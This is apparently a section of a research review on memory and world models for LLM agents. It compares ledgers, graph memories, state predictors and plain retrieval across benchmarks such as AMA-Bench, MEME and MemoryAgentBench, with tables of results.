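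Chen and colleagues found that AMA-Agent trailed full context by 12.5 to 16.9 points, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported it five points ahead across all domains. The released code lacked parts of the published design, so Chen and colleagues had to adapt it, and their version may have been weaker. Even so, when they checked 60 questions, AMA-Agent's memory contained the answer to 83% of them, compared with 10% for HippoRAG. Most of AMA-Agent's failures in this test were therefore read errors.

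*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) reports a much better result for AMA-Agent, which scored 75.3% across all 208 real logs. The paper's own system, VISTA, scored 73.1%, followed by EMem (65.1%), BM25 (57.5%) and Mem0 (53.6%). This supports AMA-Agent's lead over other memory systems, but the comparison doesn't include full context.

The full-context score varies widely between research groups. Yang, Xue and colleagues measured 65.0% for Qwen3-32B on the same 2,496 questions, 13 points higher than Zhao and colleagues' result. That difference is more than twice AMA-Agent's original lead over full context, so that lead may disappear with a different prompt or settings. Mem0 did badly in this test too, scoring 24.3%, compared with 21.9% for the model with no log.

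Newer systems have also overtaken AMA-Agent. In a June 2026 copy of AMA-Bench's *Leaderboard*, HybridFocus ranks first among systems using Qwen3-32B, with 62.5% to AMA-Agent's 56.9%. Trajectory Memory reached 69.8% in its developers' own test.

A stronger model can make up for the lack of a memory system. GPT-5.2 scored 72.3% with full context in the original study, well above Qwen3-32B with the graph. Zhao and colleagues tested AMA-Agent with GPT-5 mini only on the generated logs. AMA-Agent answered 21% of the questions, compared with 12% for the next-best memory system, but they gave no full-context score. These studies therefore do not show whether the graph would help a model that can already read the whole log well.

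### Counting events with a ledger

Some questions about a log, such as how often an agent opened each drawer, depend on many steps. To answer these, Yang, Xue and colleagues added a ledger to Trajectory Memory and called the result TallyMem. The ledger has one row per step, with the command, the object, the outcome and any change. For each question, a model specifies which rows to use and whether to count, list or group them. Ordinary code then does the calculation, and the answering model receives the result along with the selected text.

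The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy by the number of events that a question combines.

| Events to combine | Full context | Trajectory Memory | With ledger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–15 | 63.2% | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| 16–100 | 33.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| More than 100 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 48.6% |

The ledger made no clear difference on the simplest questions, but scores fell much more slowly with it as questions combined more events. The larger gpt-oss-120b showed a similar pattern. On questions that combine more than 100 events, it scored 10.8% with Trajectory Memory and 62.2% with the ledger. However, only 37 questions are that large, and TallyMem's own queries determined which size group each question fell into.

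In a second test, Yang, Xue and colleagues avoided that circularity by generating 645 questions and using separate code to work out the answers from the raw logs. Trajectory Memory answered 82.8% correctly without the ledger and 93.8% with it. Counting gets harder for a model as the number of events grows, even when it can see all of them. In 20 household logs that fitted entirely into the context window, accuracy with full context fell from 100% to 80% as the average number of events to count rose from 14 to 53.

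Across all of AMA-Bench, the ledger raised accuracy only from 69.8% to 71.1%, because few questions need it. TallyMem used a ledger result for 212 of the 2,496 questions, and accuracy on those rose from 43.9% to 59.4%. On 776 questions about the history of changes to software projects, the benefit was larger than the 1.3-point overall gain on AMA-Bench, with TallyMem scoring 49.0%, full context 39.2% and Trajectory Memory 35.2%.

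Ordinary code can write much of the ledger from a machine-generated log, which is an advantage over conversations. The travelling friends' agent needs a model to work out from their messages who paid for what. A version of the ledger without any model-written entries scored 70.8% on AMA-Bench, about the same as the full ledger's 70.4% under matching conditions. *Vestrum* (2026), which searches automatically for better agent software, also benefited from code that reads the log. It gained 10 to 12 points on AMA-Bench and scored 5.6 points higher than a method that improves only prompts.

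With code doing the counting, the most common remaining error was in what the model requested. Yang, Xue and colleagues examined 148 answers marked wrong despite a ledger result. In 51, the model had specified the wrong events or calculation. One search for "drawer 1", for example, also matched drawer 10. The benchmark's reference answer or the judge was at fault in 42 cases, and the ledger itself was wrong in 21. A person can trace a mistaken request because each result lists the filter and the steps it used, whereas a model that miscounts while reading leaves no such record.

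## World models in agents that act

TallyMem and AMA-Agent answer questions about work an agent has already finished. An agent in the middle of a job needs the same information to choose its next action, and a wrong entry in its memory can lead it to change the wrong thing. Researchers have tried to help such agents with both kinds of world model, a record of the current state and a predictor of what an action will do.

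### Records of the current state

The simplest record is a state-tracking prompt. After each action, the agent rewrites a short description of the situation, such as where it is, what it is holding and which subtasks remain, and reads it before choosing the next action. In Meyerson and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi run, an extreme case, the model saw almost nothing of the past except such a record. *AriGraph* (Anokhin and colleagues, 2024), a memory for agents that play text adventure games, uses a graph instead. A language model turns each observation into short statements, such as "the key is in the drawer", stores them as links between things, and removes statements that a new observation contradicts.

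Zhao and colleagues compared AMA-Agent's graph with full context on TextWorld games graded by difficulty. As the games got harder, success fell about as steeply with the graph as with full context. This comes close to comparing a record with the raw history at several task lengths, but difficulty is not the same as length.

There is also some reason to doubt that lost information causes most of these declines. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of predictive world models, describes a test called Task2Quiz that separately measures whether an agent completes its task and how well it can answer questions about its surroundings afterwards. As tasks got harder, success dropped sharply while the agents' knowledge of their surroundings stayed fairly stable. A better record of the surroundings would probably not have prevented much of that drop, unless the questions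 missed the facts that the harder tasks depended on.

### Business software with hidden side effects

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a copy of ServiceNow, which companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests. Its database contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows, which agents can't see. For example, when an employee is assigned more than three devices, one workflow lowers their security clearance. A second workflow then takes away any device that requires a higher clearance. The agent that assigned the device sees only a message that the assignment succeeded.

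The researchers gave agents 50 tasks, averaging 13 steps each, under two conditions. In one, agents saw only the software's normal replies. In the other, they also received a log of every database change, listing the table, column, old value and new value.

| Model | Reached the goal, replies only | Reached the goal, with log | Goal and no rule broken, replies only | Goal and no rule broken, with log |
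| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

Each task is worth two percentage points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from fully completing two tasks to 15, while Claude Opus 4.5 went only from four to seven. The log also made each task 1.6 to 2.9 times as expensive, partly because logs can be long. In one case, updating a single support request produced 88 entries.

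With or without the log, agents reached the goal but broke a rule in about 24% of tasks on average. To avoid this, an agent apparently has to work out how a changed clearance affects its next step, not just read that the clearance has changed.

This is only indirect evidence for structured memory. The software writes the log, so the log contains no write errors, and it includes changes that never appear in the agent's ordinary history. An agent that kept its own table from the normal replies would still have the old clearance recorded. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to see the state, not how best to remember it. Gupta and colleagues report only averages over all 50 tasks, which show a higher success rate but not whether success falls more slowly as tasks grow more complex.

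### Errors in records that agents write themselves

When an agent writes the record itself, mistakes can spread. In *WorldMemArena*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on 461 tasks averaging about 18 sessions each. Some tasks simulate a person's life or a long project, and others come from logs of agents operating software or robots. For each session, the researchers marked the facts a memory should keep, the facts that had changed and the remarks it should ignore, so that they could check separately what a system wrote, updated, retrieved and used in its answers.

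Liu and colleagues found that early omissions left less evidence for later questions. Wrong outputs could also enter the memory, distort later updates and lead to more invented answers. They do not report how large this effect is, so readers cannot tell how quickly errors accumulate or compare that rate with the write errors in earlier sections.

Their test consists only of questions about recorded sessions. When an agent acts, its errors can also spread through their effects on the world. If the travellers' agent enters the hotel refund twice, it will ask Chloe for €20 instead of €30. Once she pays and the agent records the payment, the ledger shows that she owes nothing, although she still owes €10. Because the payment entry is accurate, it makes the earlier mistake harder to notice.

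The systems were also poor at removing outdated facts. They received full credit for an update if they kept only the new value, half credit if they kept both, and none if they kept only the old one. A system that always added the new value and never deleted anything would score 50%. The ten systems scored between 53% and 59%, and the researchers confirm that most simply add new entries.

However, storing more facts did not reliably produce better answers, since a stored fact helps only if the system finds it. A system called M2A stored 87% of the important facts and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while A-MEM stored 53% of the facts and answered 55% of the questions correctly.

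DeepSeek-V4 answered 69% of questions correctly with the full history in its context window, but 50% when it managed its own memory in the agent program OpenClaw. Most systems did worse on the agents' logs than on the simulated lives and projects, which is consistent with the AMA-Bench results.

### How an agent plans with a predictor

A predictor allows an agent to try out actions before taking them. Most methods follow the same loop:

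1. The agent proposes several possible actions.
2. For each one, the predictor describes the likely result. To look further ahead, it imagines a next action and predicts its result too, starting from the state it has just imagined.
3. A model compares the imagined outcomes and picks the best.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the winning sequence, reads the real result and starts again.

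Suppose the travellers' agent could either send Ana €30 from Ben's payment app or ask Ana for her bank details. If the predictor has data showing that Ben is near his monthly limit, it will predict that the app will reject the transfer, so the agent will ask for the bank details instead.

The predictor can be an ordinary language model given a prompt, a model trained on records of actions and their results, or a program that follows the rules of the environment. Some predictors describe the whole next state, while others describe only what changes, which is more practical when one click alters a few lines of a long web page.

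Prediction errors compound for the same reason as action errors. Each prediction starts from the previously predicted state, so one error carries into all later predictions. A five-step forecast is entirely right about 95% of the time if each prediction is 99% accurate, but only about 33% of the time if each is 80% accurate. According to the survey, trained models predict about 99% of next states correctly in orderly text worlds such as ALFWorld. In World of Workflows, by contrast, even the strongest models almost never predicted all the changes an action would cause.

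A wrong action changes the real environment, but the agent can correct a wrong forecast once it acts and sees the result, so the forecast matters afterwards only if it led to a bad choice. Prediction errors therefore compound over the steps the agent imagines, perhaps two or three, and not over the whole task.

A good predictor could in principle flatten the curve by lowering the agent's error rate per step. To confirm this, researchers would need success rates for tasks of different lengths.

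An agent can also use both kinds of world model together. WALL-E 2.0, another system in the survey, keeps the current state as a graph of objects and relations, then uses learned rules to predict whether an action is possible and what it will change. According to the survey, it has the highest reported success on ALFWorld, but this result doesn't show how its success changes as tasks grow more complex.

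### Predictions based on tutorials

A language model may contain general knowledge of software but lack details of the program it is using. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by retrieving tutorials for that program and giving them to the predictor. The system simulates several steps in a single passage of reasoning, then ranks the simulated outcomes against one another, because scoring them separately often failed to distinguish between plausible options.

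They tested it on 87 tasks from OSWorld, which uses desktop programs, and 113 from WebArena, which uses websites. All of these tasks had tutorials. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs and includes WebDreamer, an earlier predictor that works without tutorials.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena |
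| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tutorials or predictor | 26.4% | 28.5% | 21.8% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 30.8% | 27.8% | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| WebDreamer | 28.4% | 31.2% | 24.5% | 31.9% |
| R-WoM | 37.5% | 38.5% | 28.5% | 34.6% |

On OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing from tutorials alone and about three points from WebDreamer, but ten points from R-WoM. Tutorials seem more useful for predicting what will happen than for choosing an action directly, but some of the gain may come from R-WoM's different way of ranking outcomes.

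The gain was smaller when no suitable tutorials existed and the researchers generated them from recorded runs of other tasks. The success rate on OSWorld then rose by about 3.5 percentage points for each of three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of them, rose from 45.8% to 49.3%.

Mei and colleagues also varied how far ahead the predictor looked, from one step to four. WebDreamer improved at first, then levelled off and declined beyond two steps. R-WoM improved up to three steps and then got worse, on both sets of tasks. The survey also puts the useful limit on OSWorld at three steps. This limits how many steps the agent can usefully imagine before each action, so a task with 30 real steps may still benefit. The success rates in the table combine tasks of all lengths. They show that success is higher overall, but not that it falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

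The survey cites another of their results as evidence that errors compound rapidly. Models identified the next state correctly 77–86% of the time, but only 50–65% of their complete plans matched the correct procedure. However, the second test would be harder even if errors did not compound, because the models had to write a plan from scratch. In the first test they chose between two options, so guessing would score 50%. When the models had the right tutorial, 85–95% of their plans were correct, so missing knowledge about the software probably explains most of the failures.

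### Predictions based on past mistakes

*MemWM* (2026) gives the predictor a memory of its earlier errors. During training, a model compares predicted states with real ones and turns recurring mistakes into short notes. For example, a note might record that a fridge stays open after the agent opens it, and that the predictor should not predict that the fridge is empty unless the agent has seen that it is empty. Other notes store facts that are hard to guess, such as a product's price and options.

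Before each prediction, the system looks up notes that match the current situation and the proposed action, then adds them to the predictor's prompt. If a note conflicts with what the agent has observed during the task, the observation takes priority. A second memory can provide advice to the agent itself, such as checking a product's options before buying.

The comparison below covers household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping in WebShop and simple experiments in ScienceWorld. The agent's own model received no extra training in any column.

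| Agent and test | Predictor without memory | MemWM | MemWM with advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 49.1% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 41.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld (new settings) | 12.3% | 16.6% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 55.6% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 50.0% | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld (new settings) | 20.6% | 19.9% | 21.9% |

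MemWM's predictor also had different training from the one without memory, so the notes do not account for the whole difference. A further test on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B separates the two:

| Training of the predictor | No notes during the task | Relevant notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.1% | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with notes | 54.4% | 57.0% |

Looking up notes during the task added 2.6 to 4.8 points. The content of the notes mattered. Random notes reduced the fully trained system's success rate to 47.1% and irrelevant ones to 44.0%, both well below its score with no notes.

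In another test, as the researchers removed more of the notes, the predicted states became less accurate on all three benchmarks. On ALFWorld, agents succeeded most often with all the notes, kept most of that success after moderate removal, and did worse after heavy removal. The test shows that the predictor uses its notes, but the researchers varied the amount of memory, not the length of the task.

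Better predictions do not necessarily lead to much better actions. Reinforcement learning without notes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's predicted states on ALFWorld from 0.29 to 0.85, where 1 means every fact is right, but agents' success rose only from 49.1% to 50.8%. If the agents used those same predictors, most of the newly correct facts did not affect their choices.

*MemWM* reports ALFWorld results by type of task, which allows a rough check on whether memory changes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Moving two objects should take longer than moving one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gap in success rate between these two types shrank from 69 percentage points without memory to 53 with MemWM. With Qwen3-8B, it grew from almost nothing to 16 points. The success rates imply that there were only 17 two-object tasks, so both changes are weak evidence. Overall, the evidence supports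 higher success rates with memory for most combinations of model and benchmark, but it doesn't show whether memory changes how fast success falls.

### Accurate predictions that agents fail to use

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested how agents would do with perfect predictions by letting them try actions in an exact copy of the environment. The tasks were to cross a grid with holes, navigate rooms, move objects with a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Agents could choose when to use the copy.

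| Model | Tasks in which it used the copy | Success without access | Success with access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models tested did worse with access to a world model, by four to eight points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and only slightly, although GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89% on the grid task and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban.

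Common problems included repeating the same actions, replanning without making progress and misreading the simulated results. Agents that ran more simulations also succeeded less often. Agents may run more simulations on harder tasks, so this alone doesn't show that the simulations did harm. But when Qian and colleagues instructed agents to simulate every action before taking it, average success fell further on all four kinds of task.

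This seems to conflict with the gains from R-WoM and MemWM, whose predictions were less accurate. The difference may be that software organises the planning in those two systems. It collects the options, requests a prediction for each and has a model compare them before the agent acts. Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves when to simulate, what to try and when to stop, while distinguishing imagined events from real ones in a single growing history. The models tested in that study are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle this better.

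## Benchmarks where plain retrieval matches or beats structured memory

On most tests built from conversations, a careful search of the original text does about as well as memory products that rewrite and organise it. The most thorough evidence comes from *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, published in October 2026. Its retrieval system, RAW-RAG, makes no language-model calls to prepare the history. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for fetching text and giving it to a language model.) It works as follows:

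1. Software cuts the history into windows of 256 tokens, each overlapping the next by 32, and an embedding model indexes them.
2. When a question arrives, a similarity search fetches the 128 closest windows.
3. A reranking model keeps the best 15.
4. The answering model, or reader, receives those 15 in their original wording and has to work out for itself which facts are current.

### Results on four benchmarks

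The researchers compared RAW-RAG with up to 12 memory systems on four benchmarks:

- **LoCoMo** has ten long chats between two people and 1,540 questions, more than half of which need only a single fact.
- **LongMemEval** has 500 questions, each with its own history. Some concern facts that changed.
- **MEME** comes from *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026). It has 100 simulated histories of about 35,000 tokens, in which facts change and depend on one another.
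- **MemoryAgentBench** is Hu and colleagues' benchmark, which includes the contradictory facts described earlier. Its 2,071 questions cover finding facts, learning from examples, understanding a long text as a whole and resolving conflicts.

| Benchmark | Reader | RAW-RAG | Best competing memory system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4o-mini | 89.1% | 88.1% (MemMachine) |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 93.7% | 93.1% (EverMemOS) |
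| LongMemEval | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.5% | 87.4% (Memora) |
| MEME | GPT-4o-mini | 39.3% | 37.1% (MemMachine) |
| MEME | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.2% | 44.7% (MemMachine) |
| MemoryAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 43.8% (Memora) |
| MemoryAgentBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.4% | 47.9% (Memora) |

RAW-RAG came first among the memory systems in six of the seven settings, but most of its leads are small. Its lead on LongMemEval is less than one question in 500. Only its leads on MemoryAgentBench are large, and they come mostly from the conflict-resolution questions. For those, the researchers indexed every numbered fact separately, which suits a search for the newest version of a fact. Without the conflict-resolution questions, RAW-RAG's lead over Memora shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.3 with GPT-4o-mini and from 5.5 to 0.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

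MemMachine, RAW-RAG's closest rival in three settings, also keeps the original messages and adds extracted facts to them. On a fifth benchmark, which tests whether replies suit a user's preferences, RAW-RAG came third with 49.6%, behind EverMemOS (53.3%) and MemOS (50.7%), which both write a profile of the user. Full context also beat RAW-RAG by 20 points on MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The overall result is therefore closer to a tie than a win for RAW-RAG, but even a tie weakens the case for products that do far more work to build their memories.

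### Adding structure to the same system

Memory products differ from RAW-RAG in many ways, so the researchers tested the effect of structure separately by adding one kind of structure at a time to RAW-RAG. They ran each version on MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Overall | Conflict resolution only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAW-RAG | 48.3% | 46.0% |
| Extracted facts in place of the original text | 28.7% | 21.0% |
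| A summary added to each window | 42.5% | 27.0% |
| Links between related windows | 42.5% | 26.5% |

Extracting facts lowered the score by 19.6 points, but this version also discarded the original text and kept at most six short facts per window. It did worst on learning from examples, where accuracy fell from 47.7% to 15.4%. Those questions require the model to copy a pattern from labelled sentences, and rewriting the sentences as facts may remove the pattern.

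Adding summaries lowered the score by 5.8 points, as did adding links, though both versions kept the original text. More than four fifths of both losses came from conflict resolution. On the other three abilities, both versions scored within 2.5 points of RAW-RAG. The version with links also began its search from 32 windows instead of 128, so the links may not account for its whole loss. These tests give no sign that summaries or links help, but they are weak evidence that either does harm in general.

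The researchers also tested whether a memory needs to revise its entries. When Mem0 receives new information, it decides whether to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. Updates and deletions made up 4.4% of its 33,902 decisions on LoCoMo, and only 1.9% of decisions changed or removed stored text. When the researchers turned every update into an addition and ignored every deletion, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. However, LoCoMo has no category of questions about changed facts, so updates and deletions had little chance to help.

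### Weak baselines in earlier studies

Many earlier papers reported that plain retrieval scored far below their own memory systems. The RAW-RAG paper reviewed 14 such evaluations and found that several had used a poor version of retrieval. The Mem0 paper tested chunks of 128 to 8,192 tokens but never gave the reader model more than two. The paper on Nemori, another memory system, split chats into 4,096-token chunks and reported 30% accuracy for retrieval on LoCoMo. With the same reader model and a similar requirement for short answers, RAW-RAG scored 86%.

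In tests of RAW-RAG's settings, passing on one window instead of 15 lowered the score by 11.7 points, and leaving out the reranker lowered it by 3.9. Varying the number of windows from 5 to 60 changed the score by at most 1.3 points, and window sizes from 128 to 1,024 tokens made no significant difference. The criticism is therefore convincing for studies that fetched only one or two pieces, but weaker for those that fetched five. Nobody has rerun the earlier comparisons with better retrieval, so it is unclear how much of each reported gap would disappear.

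Plain retrieval also did well in at least one earlier comparison. In Hu and colleagues' original tests with GPT-4o-mini, BM25 keyword search without reranking scored 41.5% overall, nearly the same as the graph-based HippoRAG 2 (41.6%) and well above GraphRAG (23.4%) and Mem0 (21.1%).

### Finding evidence and using it

RAW-RAG uses two measures to separate missing evidence from misused evidence. Coverage is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains enough to answer. Utilization is the share of those questions that the reader then answers correctly.

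They also tested how well each system could do with an ideal search by exporting everything the system had stored and using the correct answers to pick out the most useful entries. The table shows both sets of results on MEME, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader in the last two columns.

| System | Coverage | Utilization | Score with its own search | Score with an ideal search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
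| RAW-RAG | 76.4% | 73.8% | 39.3% | 57.5% |
| MemMachine | 70.4% | 82.7% | 37.1% | 57.5% |
| EMem | 50.1% | 86.6% | 33.8% | 48.4% |
| MemOS | 62.1% | 66.7% | 30.2% | 45.1% |
| Mem0 | 63.2% | 65.5% | 27.8% | 32.3% |
| EverMemOS | 47.6% | 76.9% | 21.6% | 51.6% |
| MemU | 35.7% | 84.2% | 19.9% | 31.1% |

RAW-RAG's strength is coverage, but its reader is less likely than EMem's or MemMachine's to answer correctly when the evidence is sufficient, perhaps because 15 pieces of raw chat are harder to read than short, tidy entries. The two effects can cancel out. MemMachine covered fewer questions than RAW-RAG but produced slightly more correct answers from sufficient evidence, 58% of all questions compared with 56%.

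An ideal search raised EverMemOS's score by 30 points, which means that much of the information it needed was in its store but hard to find. The same search raised Mem0's by less than five points. Using the original evidence, selected in the same way, gave a score of 61.6%, which suggests that Mem0 had lost or distorted much of the information when storing it. The test probably exaggerates this loss, because the researchers could export only Mem0's final store, without any values it had overwritten. RAW-RAG discards nothing and still scored four points lower than the original evidence, so the selection method also accounts for some of the gap.

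Memory systems often store a result without the steps that led to it. In the travellers' accounts, a system might store "Chloe owes Ana €30" but not the messages about the hotel, the refund and the cash that led to that debt. On MEME questions about changing facts, a judge model checked whether the retrieved text contained the needed values and the steps behind them. When RAW-RAG retrieved the values, it also retrieved the steps 62% of the time, compared with 48% for Mem0 and 10% for MemU. A ledger that keeps every dated entry would preserve these steps.

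### Searching more than once

In *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Zhou and Han (2025) introduced EMem, which uses a model to rewrite a chat as short statements. Each statement describes a whole event, such as who attended which conference, where and when. Many graph memories split such an event into several relations, which a search then has to find and recombine. A second version of EMem adds a graph that connects the events with the people and things in them. Both versions scored 78.0% on LoCoMo, and the graph added about two points on LongMemEval. These results are evidence against the need for a graph, but they don't show that searching the original chat would work as well, because both versions search the rewritten statements.

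In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the chat text unchanged and improved the search. Their agent, ReFind, searches a chat by keyword, much as a person would. It can search up to four times, choose new keywords after reading the results, and save useful passages for the reader. The search tool shows the messages around each match, favours sessions with several matches, and skips sessions it has already returned. It can also filter by date.

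On six MemoryAgentBench tests of finding facts and handling updates, ReFind averaged 58.2% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 53.2% for HippoRAG 2 and 48.8% for a single keyword search. Li and colleagues took the scores for the other systems from Hu and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those systems.

ReFind was also tested on LongMemEval histories of two lengths, with GPT-5-mini as the model. Such comparisons are rare, and this one shows roughly how accuracy changes with length.

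| System | About 115,000 tokens | About 500,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Similarity search | 80.0% | 26.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| GraphRAG | 84.0% | 66.7% |
| ReFind limited to one search | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| ReFind | 93.2% | 89.3% |

Similarity search and HippoRAG 2 tied on the shorter histories, but on the longer ones similarity search lost 53 points and HippoRAG 2 lost only 13. On these figures, structure reduced the decline compared with a basic search. ReFind, which has no such structure, lost only four points, so repeated searching may offer the same benefit. A simpler agent that could search repeatedly but had none of ReFind's special features scored 78.7% on the shorter histories and 82.2% on the longer ones.

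The longer set has only 15 questions, so one answer changes a score by almost seven points. The two sets also contain different questions. Full context was at a disadvantage too, because GPT-5-mini's 400,000-token window is too small for the longer histories. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the very large drop for similarity search, but it could explain the smaller differences.

### The cost of building a memory

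Plain retrieval is much faster to set up. The RAW-RAG researchers gave several systems the same conversation of 1,710 messages, close to a million tokens, one message at a time. RAW-RAG took 20 minutes to process it. MemOS, the next fastest, took more than three hours, and Memora took 27 hours.

A prepared memory can recover some of this time through faster searches. On ten MEME histories, Mem0 took 67 minutes to build its memory and about 1.1 seconds to search it for each question. RAW-RAG took 50 seconds to build its index and 2.3 seconds per search. At those speeds, Mem0 would save time overall only after about 3,200 questions about the same ten histories.

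Mem0 compares better on cost, because its short entries give the answering model less text to process. In Jung and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1-mini, Mem0 cost about $0.10 per history to build and $0.01 to answer the questions. BM25 cost nothing to build and $0.04 to answer them, so Mem0 would become cheaper overall after roughly three times as many questions per history. ReFind searches repeatedly, so it does even more of its work when a question is asked. It makes about five model calls per question, which took around 40 seconds in most of its timed runs.

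### Chains of dependent changes

Nearly every system fails MEME's "cascade" questions, in which a change to one fact implies a change to another, but the average scores do not show this. For example, a user might say early on that they will switch to a drug called Thrynexol if they develop high blood pressure, and much later mention a diagnosis of high blood pressure. If then asked which medication the user takes, a system should answer Thrynexol, although no message states that the user has switched. MEME uses invented names so that models cannot rely on general knowledge.

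A search for "medication" is likely to find the old prescription and may find the rule, but it will probably miss the diagnosis, which doesn't resemble the question. RAW-RAG answered about 4% of cascade questions correctly, and no memory system in the same comparison reached 10%. The researchers also gave readers the whole history, and then only the sessions with the relevant evidence.

| What the reader receives | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
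| --- | --- | --- |
| RAW-RAG's search results | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| The best memory system's results | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| The whole history | 3.7% | 48.2% |
| Only the relevant sessions | 1.8% | 82.3% |

Finding the evidence is the main obstacle for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which can usually work out the change when it has the right text. Its score falls 34 points when it has to pick that text out of the whole history, and a further 44 when it depends on RAW-RAG's search.

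GPT-4o-mini fails even when given exactly the right sessions, so better retrieval alone cannot help it. But in another test, it answered 34% of cascade questions correctly when given relevant sessions and a description of the kind of change involved. It apparently fails partly because it doesn't check on its own whether an old fact still holds.

Jung and colleagues found the same mixture of causes. Accuracy on cascades stayed near zero when they retrieved 20 or 40 pieces of text instead of five, even though the retrieved text contained both the rule and the change in 45% of the failures. Accuracy with similarity search rose to 34% when they told the reader to find the rule, check whether its condition had changed, and then answer. But those instructions give the reader the solution method, and using them for every question cut accuracy on exact recall from 95% to 55%.

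Structure helped most when a strong model did the reasoning in advance. Jung and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 keep notes in a single markdown file, which a weaker model used to answer the questions. Opus recorded which facts depended on which. When a fact changed, it looked for notes that depended on that fact and rewrote them. The weaker model could then find the new medication stated plainly.

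On 20 histories, accuracy on cascades rose from zero with notes written by GPT-4.1-mini to 32%, and accuracy on questions where a change leaves the answer unknown rose from 8% to 60%. The model that produced these gains did not similarly improve Mem0 or Graphiti, a graph memory, because both split the text into separate facts and lost the conditions that connected them.

Opus's notes cost about 23 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini's. Accuracy also fell from 95% to 60% on exact recall and from 70% to 20% on listing a fact's past values, perhaps because Opus replaced old wording and values as it revised. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on cascades by reading the whole history, although in a different set-up.

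### Why other experiments favour structure

Most of the experiments in which structured memory did well used questions that depend on many facts. RAW-RAG gives its reader 15 windows, or at most about 3,800 tokens before it adds the surrounding messages. That is enough for most questions in LoCoMo and LongMemEval, but it could not hold 250 payments scattered through a long chat. Even on MEME questions that combine three facts, RAW-RAG scores only 19% and 21% with the two readers, while EMem scores 36% with both.

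Some of those experiments also used a weaker search. StructMemEval, for instance, mainly compared organised notes with a search that returned ten messages. RAW-RAG might have narrowed the gap between the two, but fetching more text can also lower accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on MemoryAgentBench fell by 14 points when the number of retrieved windows rose from 60 to 120.

The RAW-RAG results also show much more about how reliable the systems are overall than about how quickly reliability falls as tasks grow more complex. The researchers did not lengthen a history while keeping its questions the same, or add changes one at a time. Results at the two LongMemEval lengths suggest that systems that tie at one length can differ considerably at another, and MEME's cascade scores are too close to zero to show a rate of decline.

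Accuracy can fall steeply as a text grows if facts in it change. Hu and colleagues tested o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on questions that combine several overwritten facts. With the full text in context, its accuracy fell from 80% to 14% as the text grew from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens. ReFind, which searches the raw text, did not solve the problem either, scoring 8.8% with GPT-4o-mini on the full-length version of the test.

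RAW-RAG limits its conclusion to questions about recorded conversations. Logs of an agent's actions may behave differently, and plain similarity search did worse than full context on AMA-Bench. RAW-RAG also depends on a reader model that can work out the current state from old messages, and the paper leaves open whether a prepared record would help weaker readers. Stronger models do not always favour raw retrieval. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini, BM25's average on four tests rose by only 1.4 points, while that of MIRIX, a memory system run by several agents, rose by 9.7. MIRIX still scored lower, at 25.6% compared with 40.2% for BM25.

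Some jobs need a maintained record no matter how well an agent answers questions. For example, other software may need to read the current balance directly, or a user may ask the agent to forget something. On MEME's deletion questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAW-RAG stopped reporting the removed fact only 29% of the time, compared with 48% for MemMachine. Even when the agent stops reporting a fact, that fact may still be in the archive.

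## Long unattended runs in practice

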